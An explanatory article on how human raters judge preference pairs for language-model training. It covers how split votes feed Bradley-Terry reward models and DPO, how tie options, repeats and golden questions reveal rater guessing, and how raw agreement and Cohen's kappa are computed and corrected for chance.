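# Measuring when human raters cannot tell good from bad model outputs

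## What raters are asked and what it means that they cannot tell

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots, use human judgment to train models toward the answers people prefer and to compare finished models. In both cases, raters judge preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt (the text a user typed) and two answers, and the rater says which answer is better. A rater may be a crowd worker, a contractor, an expert or an ordinary user. Often several raters judge the same pair and split nearly evenly, and someone then has to interpret the split.

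Preference-based training teaches a model to produce the kind of answers that raters preferred. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it as one of three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The other two are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems. Developers use preferences for everything a program cannot easily check, such as whether an explanation is clear or its tone is right.

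### From a vote to a trained model

Suppose the prompt is "A town has 1,000 people and grows by 5% a year. How many will it have in ten years?" Answer A is "About 1,629." Answer B gives the same number and shows the working.

The chip company NVIDIA published its instructions to raters for one dataset, which makes it easy to follow what happens to such a pair. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let raters call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or declare neither valid. Raters could use a search engine but not another language model, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. They had no option to mark a tie, so if they thought two answers tied, they were to mark the shorter one as slightly better. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, contrasts Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, which offered a tie, with an eight-point scale from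 Anthropic that made raters favor one answer.

Three to five raters judged each pair. Wang and colleagues coded the votes from −3 (A much better) to +3 (B much better), kept the three votes closest to one another, averaged them and rounded. Votes of +2, +1 and +1 on the town pair average 1.33, so B goes into the training data as slightly better. Votes of +1, +1 and −1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0, a tie. Wang and colleagues publish ties but leave them out when they train a reward model. They discard a pair altogether if its three kept votes lie more than two steps apart, or if any rater found neither answer valid.

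Under these rules, a pair whose three kept votes point in both directions is always either a tie or discarded, because the scale has no zero. With five raters, dissent can also disappear earlier, when the votes are reduced to three. Votes of +1, +1, +1, −2 and −2 leave three identical votes, and the pair enters training as if all five raters had agreed.

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give each answer a score. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing its last layer with a layer that outputs a single number. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of the two answers. The usual link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry rule, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

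P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, which for each vote is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the rule gave to that vote.

| Gap r_A − r_B | P(A beats B) | Odds for A | Loss if the vote goes to A | Loss if the vote goes to B |
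|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20 to 1 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If a hundred raters voted on one pair and split 50 to 50, the total loss would be lowest at a score gap of 0. If they split 73 to 27, it would be lowest at a gap of about 1. But in a typical dataset each answer is compared with only one other answer, and only once, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*. The loss on a single vote for B always falls as the gap widens in B's favor, whether the rater studied both answers or guessed. The rest of the data limits how far the scores move, because one network scores every answer and similar answers get similar scores.

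In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the scores are dependable only for answers like those the raters saw.

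Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived its loss, which for one pair is:

L = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer that won the vote and y_l the one that lost. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The positive number β controls how far the model may move from that copy. The formula is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with β times the log of the probability ratio in place of the reward model's score. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser. The gap is then 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) ≈ 0.14,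 and the implied chance that the winner beats the loser is 0.53. The loss is still high, so training keeps pushing the two answers' probabilities apart, even if a coin toss decided the winner.

### Several causes, one even split

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, an even split can only mean that the two scores are equal. This would be reasonable if a rater's chance of picking the better answer fell toward one half as the true difference in quality shrank, an assumption that Sun and colleagues state explicitly. The assumption is plausible for many pairs, but variants of the town question show how answers of different quality can produce an even split, and how equal answers can fail to produce one.

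Suppose the two answers are "About 1,629 people" and "Roughly 1,629 people," which are equally good. Raters who must choose would pick at random, no matter how many of them there were. Under the rule about shorter answers, they would all choose "About 1,629 people," and the record would show perfect agreement on a pair with no difference in quality.

Now suppose both answers show the growth year by year in a neat table, but one table ends at 1,629 and the other at 1,692, with two digits swapped. One answer is plainly better, but a rater who only glances at the ten tidy rows in each will miss the difference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists hard-to-detect errors among the reasons raters disagree.

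Most of that list concerns raters who want different things. If one response is just "About 1,629" and the other teaches compound growth in four paragraphs, someone filling in a form wants the number and a student may want the lesson. Both see the difference, and both would probably choose the same way tomorrow. Zhang and colleagues include differences over length, format, technical level and taste in this category, along with prompts that can be read two ways. One of their examples asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one response the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it printed a command prompt and waited for input. Raters have to guess which of these the user meant because they didn't write the prompts, as Ouyang and colleagues note of their own project.

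Raters may also interpret the question differently. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful," which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These raters could choose different outputs even if they shared all their values.

Some raters are not trying. Anyone who reads the answers "1,629" and "50" can choose between them, but a rater who clicks through without reading will pick each about half the time. A conscientious rater can produce the same even split. Many people have no view on whether "Happy to help!" or "Glad to help!" is the better opening before the number, and they choose one only because they have to. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a term from survey research.

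In each of these cases ten raters might split five to five, and the count alone does not show why. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) calls it a difficult question whether disagreement comes from differing opinions, low confidence or uneven quality of work.

Raters can also make a shared error, where many of them are wrong in the same direction, and a check that looks only for disagreement will miss it. Suppose one answer reads "5% of 1,000 is 50, and ten times 50 is 500, so 1,500," and the other reads only "1,000 × 1.05^10 ≈ 1,629." The first answer is wrong but easier to follow, and nine raters in ten might choose it. The Bradley-Terry rule turns nine votes in ten into a gap of log 9, about 2.2, in favor of the wrong answer, and training moves the language model toward it.

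### Why the cause matters

Raters' votes can split because the two answers are equal, in which case every user is content with either one, or because raters have opposed tastes, in which case half of the users get the answer they did not want. The votes look alike in both cases, and someone who cares only about average approval might argue that the cases are equivalent because neither answer wins more votes.

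The remedies differ too. When the answers are equally good, more votes of the same kind add nothing, and the pair can be recorded as a tie. When raters miss the swapped digits, more votes do not help if the new raters also skim, but a calculator or ten more minutes would. An expert could settle the arithmetic, but not whether people want the number or the lesson. When raters differ over what they want, it helps to record who voted for what and to decide deliberately whom the model should suit. Zhang and colleagues hold that a reward model should ideally treat such a pair as a tie, or give its preferred answer only a smaller advantage. If raters read "helpful" in different ways, the instructions need rewriting. For non-attitudes, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding the votes or giving them less weight.

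A team that wrongly files the swapped digits under "no difference" loses an example that could have taught the model accuracy, and a team that mistakes careless clicks for diversity of opinion will model tastes that nobody has. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot.

### Indistinguishable to whom

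An undecided pair is one on which the votes collected so far split nearly evenly, for whatever reason. An indistinguishable pair is one on which raters of a given kind would choose each answer with probability 0.5. A few votes provide little evidence about that probability. Four independent votes on an indistinguishable pair split two to two with probability 0.375, but the same split still occurs with probability 0.26 if 70% of such raters favor A. Four raters who are all guessing will all agree one time in eight.

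Whether raters can tell two answers apart also depends on who they are, how much time they have and what they are asked, so a claim that they cannot is incomplete unless it specifies all three. The tables that end in 1,629 and 1,692 may be indistinguishable to people who have thirty seconds and no calculator, but the same people can tell them apart with five minutes and a spreadsheet. Asking "Which table ends with the right number?" instead of "Which answer is better?" might also be enough, since it directs them to the last row. Xu and Jurgens point out more generally that a text can be unambiguous under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another.

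The definition applies to a group of raters. If half of them always want the bare number and half always want the lesson, the pair is indistinguishable for the group even though nobody is guessing. Sorting the raters by what they want removes the tie. Showing the same raters the pair again, once they have forgotten their first answer, would separate preference from guessing. Raters with a firm preference would repeat their earlier choice nearly every time, while raters who guess would repeat it about half the time.

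Votes collected without repeats or a tie option cannot provide this information afterwards, so the work starts with designing the collection. The next step is to measure agreement, correct for the agreement that guessing alone would produce, and examine the votes behind a low figure. Statistical models can then estimate from the votes which answer is better and how reliable each rater is, but the team needs to check these estimates against answers of known quality, because errors that raters share distort them too. The team then has a basis for deciding whether to discard undecided pairs, train on them as ties or give them less weight, and for judging how far low agreement limits what a model can learn from human preferences.

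## Collecting judgments that can reveal guessing

Before rating starts, a team chooses the answer buttons, the order of the items and the details it will store. These choices determine much of what it can learn from the votes.

### A tie button or a forced choice

When raters must choose a winner, a guess looks the same as a confident vote. A tie button lets them report that they see no difference. If five raters compare "About 1,629 people" with "Roughly 1,629 people," five ties are more informative than a three-to-two split.

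The argument for making raters choose, with no tie option, is that people often perceive differences they aren't sure of. Suppose 60 of 100 raters would pick answer A if they had to choose. Given a tie button, 70 of them might press it and the other 30 might split 18 to 12. The share preferring A is still 60%, but the evidence is much weaker. If raters were choosing at random with equal odds, at least 60 of 100 would pick A about 3% of the time, and at least 18 of 30 would do so about 18% of the time. Raters also differ in how readily they press the tie button, and someone in a hurry may press it whenever a pair looks hard to compare. Statistical models of ties can estimate this tendency, but only from data collected with a tie button.

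It is also unclear what people mean by a tie. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The site turns these votes into model ratings using methods related to those used in chess, where a draw counts as evidence that the players are equal. In the Elo system, for example, a model's rating changes after each comparison by K(y − E), where y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, E is the result predicted by the current ratings, and K sets the step size. A model rated 200 points above its opponent has an E of 0.76, so a draw lowers its rating by 0.26K and raises its opponent's by the same amount.

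In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether draws deserve this treatment, using three datasets from the site with about 160,000 comparisons in total. They went through the votes in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the update after every draw improved predictions by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though draws were still among the results to predict. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

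They then had the language model GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, and draws became slightly rarer only in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps. A strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of France, so a draw is weak evidence about how the models compare. This is mostly reassuring for a team collecting preference pairs, because it wants the two answers judged.

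Tang and colleagues seem to have counted two kinds of vote as draws, because visitors could vote either that the answers tied or that both were bad. Draws made up 30% to 40% of the comparisons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad" votes in the site's public log, or 35.7% together. If the draws include both, two correct answers to an easy question and two failures at a hard one fall into the same category, and the true link between ties and easy prompts may be stronger than 1.37.

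### When both answers are bad

Two equally good answers can be recorded as a tie, but a model probably should not learn anything from two equally wrong ones, so a separate button for rejecting both is useful. Rejecting both requires a different sort of judgment from choosing between A and B, because it depends on the voter's own standard as well as on how the answers compare. In a simple model described by Chen and colleagues, a voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below some threshold, and otherwise picks the better one.

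Chen and colleagues examined whether that standard stays the same over time. They analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters learned the models' names only after voting. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose for all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

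The share of ties did not change. Votes for one answer became rarer, but voters who chose one in 2024 picked the stronger model as often in August as in January. The stronger model's share was not steady in the first months of the data, when it fell as much as nine points below its May 2023 level. Few people voted in those months, and 92% of the votes come from 2024.

Controls for the language, content, difficulty and length of the prompts lowered the rise only to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 on easy English prompts, so harder questions do not seem to fully explain it. The log contains no text, so Chen and colleagues could not compare votes on identical prompts, but they could follow voters by network address. Among voters who returned over at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month. These people either demanded more or noticed more flaws, and it is unclear from the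 votes which. Either way, a "both are bad" vote from 2023 does not mean the same as one from 2024, so a team that uses such votes as a fixed quality bar needs to know when each was cast.

### How much better, and how sure

A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" records how strongly raters prefer an output, which a choice between two buttons does not. On the NVIDIA scale described earlier, votes of +1 and −1 average zero, and so do votes of +3 and −3. The first pair comes from two people who barely saw a difference, and the second from two people who saw a clear difference but chose opposite sides. The NVIDIA rules record closely spaced votes as a tie and discard widely spaced ones, but the discarded votes are better evidence of opposed tastes.

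The strength of a preference is easy to confuse with confidence in it. Suppose a rater without a calculator notices that one growth table ends at 1,629 and the other at 1,692. The rater knows that one answer is much better but doesn't know which. A single scale can't record that, so the rater will probably choose "slightly better," just like someone who found a trivial difference in wording. A separate question about confidence distinguishes these cases and identifies pairs on which a calculator or an expert would help.

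Raters use both scales differently. Where one person chooses "much better," another may choose "slightly better," so a team should compare a vote with the same rater's other votes before it compares raters. Raters can also be confident about an error they share. Those who prefer the clear but wrong calculation that ends at 1,500 will often be confident in their choice.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option and advise teams to track how often raters use it. They note that answers in opinion surveys shift dramatically when people are allowed to say they don't know. The option works only if raters lose nothing by using it. A contractor who suspects that hesitation counts as poor work will keep giving judgments even when unsure.

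### Scores or comparisons

Instead of comparing answers, raters can score them one at a time. This saves work when a prompt has many answers, since nine answers need nine scores but 36 pairwise comparisons. Scores also show whether the answers are any good. But a score, like a "both are bad" vote, depends on the rater's own standard, which can drift over months or shift within an hour after a few excellent answers.

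A team can correct for the slow drift if it plans ahead. Chen and colleagues looked at 18 unchanged models with many votes and found that 17 seemed to have become worse, with rejections across all 18 rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. They then estimated each month's drift from pairs that did not involve the model in question and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. Any team could do the same by including a fixed set of items in every batch. Fixed prompts with fixed answers would be a stricter reference than fixed models, which are still given new prompts.

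For every pair, they advise asking raters for both a forced choice between the answers and a separate verdict on whether each is acceptable. This seems the best option for most preference data because it keeps the steadier comparative judgment and still identifies pairs in which both answers fail.

### Swapped sides and repeated pairs

Suppose raters who see no difference click on the left answer 60% of the time. If answer A is always shown on the left, it wins 60 votes in 100 on a pair that nobody can tell apart. Randomizing the sides for each vote cancels this bias in the total, but it doesn't identify the raters who have it. To find them, a team has to show some pairs twice with the sides swapped. Ghafouri and colleagues define order consistency as the share of such pairs on which a rater picks the same answer both times, though they do not measure it. A rater who guesses at random would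 score about 50%, and one who always clicks left would score zero. If the sides stayed the same, the rater who always clicks left would get a perfect score, which is a good reason to swap them on every repeat.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out what a repeat rate implies about a rater. They assume that the rater judges a share η of the items with care and tosses a coin on the rest. Coin tosses match half the time. Careful judgments match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for some wavering even by a careful rater. The chance that two labels on the same pair match is then:

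P(match) = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If a rater's labels match on 85% of repeats and δ is zero, the rater took care on 70% of the items. If δ is 0.1, the same match rate implies that the rater took care on 78% of them.

The weak point is δ, which Liu and colleagues expect to be small. δ is 1 when a rater has no preference between two equally good answers. The formula then gives 50% whatever the value of η, so a conscientious rater who receives many close pairs looks careless. A team can guard against this by also repeating some pairs with an obvious difference. If a rater chooses consistently on those pairs but changes answers on the others, the rater is paying attention and the other pairs are hard.

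The usual alternative is an audit, in which an expert relabels some of the rater's items. Audits work badly on close pairs. In the same model, if 60% of careful raters would choose A and the expert has a 60% chance of choosing it, a perfectly careful rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time, while a rater who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time. If both figures are 95%, the careful rater agrees about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues estimate that, for three preference datasets with many close pairs, an audit needs 100 to 500 labels per rater, even under ideal assumptions. They note that a company that can pay experts for that much work could have them do the rating instead.

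Repeating some of each rater's items is less expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of them, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough, and that is enough to catch blatant guessers. With 20 repeats, a rater who tosses a coin gets 15 or more matches only 2% of the time, and a rater with a long-run match rate of 90% gets fewer than 15 only 1% of the time. Milder cases need more repeats. With δ at 0.1, a rater who guesses on a fifth of the items matches 86% of the time, and one who never guesses matches 95% of the time. Telling these two apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about a hundred repeats.

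### What existing repeats show

Planned repeats are rare in public preference data, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for accidental ones in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. They found that when the same person scored answers to near-identical prompts, the scores were at least 15 points apart about a fifth of the time, or in 136 cases. In more than half of these, the answers were different and so may have deserved different scores. Only 44 of the 136 cases had the same prompt, answer and model. Scores in those cases differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35.

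Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 into four groups.

| Group | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no view but must give a score | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello," scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
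| Measurement artifact: the rater misread the answer or the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply that agrees with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of the 44 cases selected because their scores diverged, not of all labels. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many identical repeats received similar scores, and they acknowledge that the analysis gives no base rate. Accidental repeats are also an unusual sample. PRISM participants typed their own prompts in live conversations, and a model is most likely to give exactly the same answer twice when the exchange is very short. This probably explains why greetings, thanks and similar phrases make up 18 of the 44 cases.

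Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases by judgment, coding each one by hand on five points: the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of the scores, whether the criteria for a good answer conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. They report no comparison between independent coders. As evidence that the groups are meaningful, they note that all 18 generic exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 cases with subjective, value-laden or task-based content were. But content type was one of the five points, and they regarded a preference about a greeting as implausible from the start, so the pattern largely follows from the coding.

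The PRISM cases show that some people give very different scores to identical answers. They don't show how many of these people would also reverse a choice between two answers, because a rater in a generous mood may raise both scores and still prefer the same answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied rewording, using ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100, without seeing any answers. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs of these prompts equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one request for dangerous reactor instructions 100 and the other version 0.

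Across the three pairs, the rate was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding flaws in software, and 24% for the reactor prompts. The average ratings of the two reactor prompts also differed by 15 points, so many raters may have seen a difference in meaning that the researcher who matched the prompts did not. A bigger problem is that nobody rated an identical PluriHarms prompt twice, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the wording and how much would have appeared on a plain repeat.

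Ghafouri and colleagues state in the main text that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of the prompts. For the analysis in the appendix, they split the raters at the median of an inconsistency measure, repeatedly drew five raters from a group and took the majority verdict, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 (7.3%) when only the less consistent half voted. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore changes about 11% of the verdicts, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two percentages together.

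Even the 11% needs careful interpretation, because "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The measure divides how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by how much they vary among random prompts. Someone who distinguishes sharply between a mild and a severe request on the same theme will score as inconsistent. Removing half the raters at random would presumably change some verdicts too, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't give that comparison. The more consistent half also rated the prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering by this measure makes the verdicts stricter without necessarily making them more accurate.

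### Questions with known answers

A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice each time a pair is repeated, even if the order of the answers is swapped. To catch this, a team needs to mix in golden questions, which are pairs whose better answer it already knows, among the ordinary ones.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that golden questions must meet two requirements. The answer must be certain, because a rater who gives an unexpected answer on a matter of taste has done nothing wrong. The question must also look like all the others, because otherwise raters can concentrate only on the test questions. A common attention check, such as "please select Response 2," meets only the first requirement.

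They compared the two approaches with 90 people on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were checks, and received a bonus for passing both. Half the participants got golden questions and half got the same pairs with an instruction added. Those who passed the golden questions were right on 92.2% of the other pairs, and those who failed were right on 81.1%. In the group that got instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

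Both checks separated better raters from worse ones, the golden questions by 11 points and the instructions by 7, but with seven other pairs per person and 45 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The participants who failed still did much better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Two questions are too few to identify someone who is guessing at random, since one in four such raters would pass both. With ten questions, about one in a thousand would get them all right.

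Liu, Cai and colleagues find golden questions cheaply by taking the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and they suggest that experts then check them. The check is essential because a reward model trained on votes for clearly written but wrong arithmetic will be confident about the wrong answer. Including pairs in which the correct answer is shorter or plainer also helps, because otherwise a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass again. Raters may come to recognize a small set of golden questions and share the answers, so a team needs a steady supply of new questions.

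Passing an easy test shows that a rater reads the answers and understands the task, but it takes a harder test to show whether the rater would notice two swapped digits.

### Who cast each vote

These checks assess individual raters, so the team has to store each vote separately, with a code for the rater who cast it. If the record contains only "three to two" and one of the five raters turns out to have guessed, nobody can tell whether the corrected count is three to one or two to two. Each pair also needs votes from several raters, because one rater's votes cannot show whether the public is divided. The number of votes needed depends on how close the pair is.

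Screening people in advance is unlikely to replace this record, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent on their within-theme measure.

A code does not guarantee that the judgment is the rater's own. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media found that OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to train the company's AI, according to Schwartz (2026) in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*. The passages Schwartz quotes concern training work in general, so they don't establish that anyone used AI to compare answers. But raters have a reason to do so, because comparing two long texts is tedious and a chatbot can do it in seconds.

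Copied verdicts raise agreement without adding information. Suppose raters cannot tell two outputs apart, and a share q of them paste the pair into the same chatbot, which always gives the same verdict, while the others guess. Two raters drawn at random then agree with probability q² + (1 − q²)/2. That is 50% if nobody copies, 58% if 40% of them do and about 75% if 70% do, so raters begin to look as if they can tell the outputs apart. If four of five votes are copies and the fifth rater disagrees, the four-to-one result reflects only two separate judgments, and all four raters who copied repeat any mistake the chatbot made. The effect is weaker if raters use different chatbots.

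When raters submit a chatbot's judgments as their own, the team counts several copies of one model's output as independent votes. This may do no harm on questions of fact if the chatbot judges better than a tired contractor, but the team is paying for evidence of what people prefer. It would do better to collect the chatbot's judgments openly and label them as such.

Raters who copy their judgments from a chatbot will probably do well on repeats and on easy golden questions. Golden pairs that common chatbots get wrong should be more revealing, as should voting times too short for reading and written reasons that resemble one another. Repeating pairs with the answers swapped may catch a few more, since language models that act as judges tend to favor an answer because of its position.

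### A minimal plan

Suppose a team wants five votes on each of 2,000 pairs and has 20 raters, who judge 500 pairs each. The following would cover the main checks:

1. Draw the sides at random for every vote and force a choice. Then ask whether the rater saw a difference that mattered or guessed, and whether each answer is acceptable. Allow "cannot judge."
2. Give each rater 20 golden pairs, spread among the ordinary ones. Include some with a plain or short correct answer and some that chatbots get wrong.
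3. On a later day, show each rater 25 earlier pairs again with the sides swapped. Take ten from the golden pairs and 15 from ordinary pairs on which the votes have split.
4. Store every vote with the rater's code, the sides, the time taken and the version of the instructions.

The golden pairs and repeats add 900 votes to 10,000, or 9%, and the extra questions add some time to each vote. If collection runs for months, including the same few pairs in every batch will show whether raters' standards of acceptability are changing.

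Fifteen repeats are too few to learn much about one rater's close decisions, but the 300 repeats from all 20 raters are enough for a rough description of the undecided pairs as a group.

| What raters do on the undecided pairs | How they do on the golden pairs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Say they guessed, and often switch on the repeat | Well | The answers are equally good, or raters miss the difference |
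| Say they saw a difference, and repeat their choice | Well | Raters want different things or read the question differently |
| Often switch, whatever they say | Badly | Raters are not reading |

The first row still mixes pairs of equally good answers with pairs where raters overlooked an error, such as the swapped digits. To separate them, the team can give 50 of these pairs back to the same raters, with a calculator, a search engine and ten minutes per pair.

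## Computing agreement and correcting it for chance

Most teams first calculate how often two raters gave the same label. The result depends on how many labels the raters could choose from, how often they used each one, and how the team handled ties. The same votes can give 63% or 87% agreement depending only on the rule for ties.

### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. If more than two people judged a pair, the team compares each of them with each of the others. When r raters judge a pair and r_q of them choose label q, agreement on that pair is:

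Σ_q r_q(r_q − 1) / (r(r − 1))

Agreement for the dataset is the average over all pairs of answers. Suppose five raters judge two answers to the town question and split three to two. The five raters form ten pairs. In three of these, both raters voted for the winner, and in one, both voted for the loser, so agreement is 40%. A four-to-one split gives 60%. If all five raters toss coins, the splits vary and agreement averages 50%.

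Two raters who guess evenly among the options agree 50% of the time with two options, 33% with three and 25% with four, so raw agreement figures from different tasks are hard to compare. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters chose the best of four texts, and two raters made the same choice 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Researchers who did the same work agreed with each other about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). (The survey attributes the 38% and 46% to comparisons between researchers and raters, but the original table lists them as agreement between raters.) In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers compared two summaries at a time and agreed 73% of the time. This is higher than 60%, but researchers choosing between two summaries were much more likely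 to agree by chance than those choosing among four texts.

### Cohen's kappa and the forced choice

Chance-corrected agreement takes the luck out. Most measures of it have the same form:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the raw agreement and E is the agreement expected if the raters' labels were independent. The numerator is the agreement above chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. For the researchers who chose among four texts, kappa is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47. For those who compared two summaries, it is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, so the two groups agreed about equally well once chance is taken into account.

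The measures differ in how they estimate E. Cohen's kappa suits two raters who label the same items, and it uses each rater's own habits. If the first rater gives a label to a share p₁ of the items and the second gives it to a share p₂, and there are only two labels, then:

E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The formula for kappa simplifies for a forced choice between two answers if the team numbers the answers in each pair at random. Each number is then equally likely to belong to the better answer, so in the long run every rater picks "answer 1" half the time, whatever their taste. E is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, and kappa is (A − ½) / ½, or 2A − 1. For example, agreement of 63% gives a kappa of 0.26.

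Numbering the answers at random matters because the formula otherwise counts raters' shared preference for a stronger model as chance agreement. Suppose that "answer 1" always came from the stronger model, which wins 80% of each rater's votes. E rises to 0.68, and raw agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.38. With random numbering, the same votes would have given 0.60.

A kappa of 0.26 can mean that raters can tell the answers apart on only 26% of the pairs, but it can also arise when they can tell them apart, imperfectly, on every pair. If raters all agree on 26% of the pairs and choose at random between the two answers on the other 74%, raw agreement is 0.26 + 0.74/2 = 63%. Raw agreement is also 63% if no pairs are indistinguishable and every rater has a 75.5% chance of picking the more popular answer on each one. A team should treat these two datasets very differently, but a single agreement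 figure can't separate them.

### When nearly all the labels are the same

Raters use both labels equally in forced choices with random numbering, but not in other questions. If a team also asks whether each answer is acceptable, and the models are good, nearly all the labels will be "good," and kappa can give strange results. Suppose the same two raters label two sets of 100 answers as good or bad, and in each set they disagree on ten answers, five in each direction.

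| | Both say good | Both say bad | Raters disagree | Raw agreement | E | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Skewed set | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the skewed set, each rater called five of the 100 answers bad, and they never chose the same one, so they agreed on 90. Two people who each assigned five "bad" labels at random would agree on 90.5 answers on average. Kappa is negative because the raters agreed slightly less often than that.

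Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the low value is defensible because nothing in these labels suggests that either rater can recognize a bad answer. However, the labels provide little evidence either way. If the raters had agreed on one bad answer (89 good, one bad, ten disputed), kappa would be 0.11, and if they had agreed on five, it would be 0.44. A low kappa on skewed labels therefore often means that the sample held too few bad answers to show whether the raters can recognize them.

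A similar pattern appears in *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms. Language models had to find an idiom for a given meaning, and two native speakers labeled each result as correct, incorrect (a real idiom with the wrong meaning) or hallucinated (an invented idiom). The speakers agreed more often on Qwen3-235B's outputs (94.0%) than on GPT-4.1's (91.5%), but kappa was lower for Qwen3-235B (0.58) than for GPT-4.1 (0.84).

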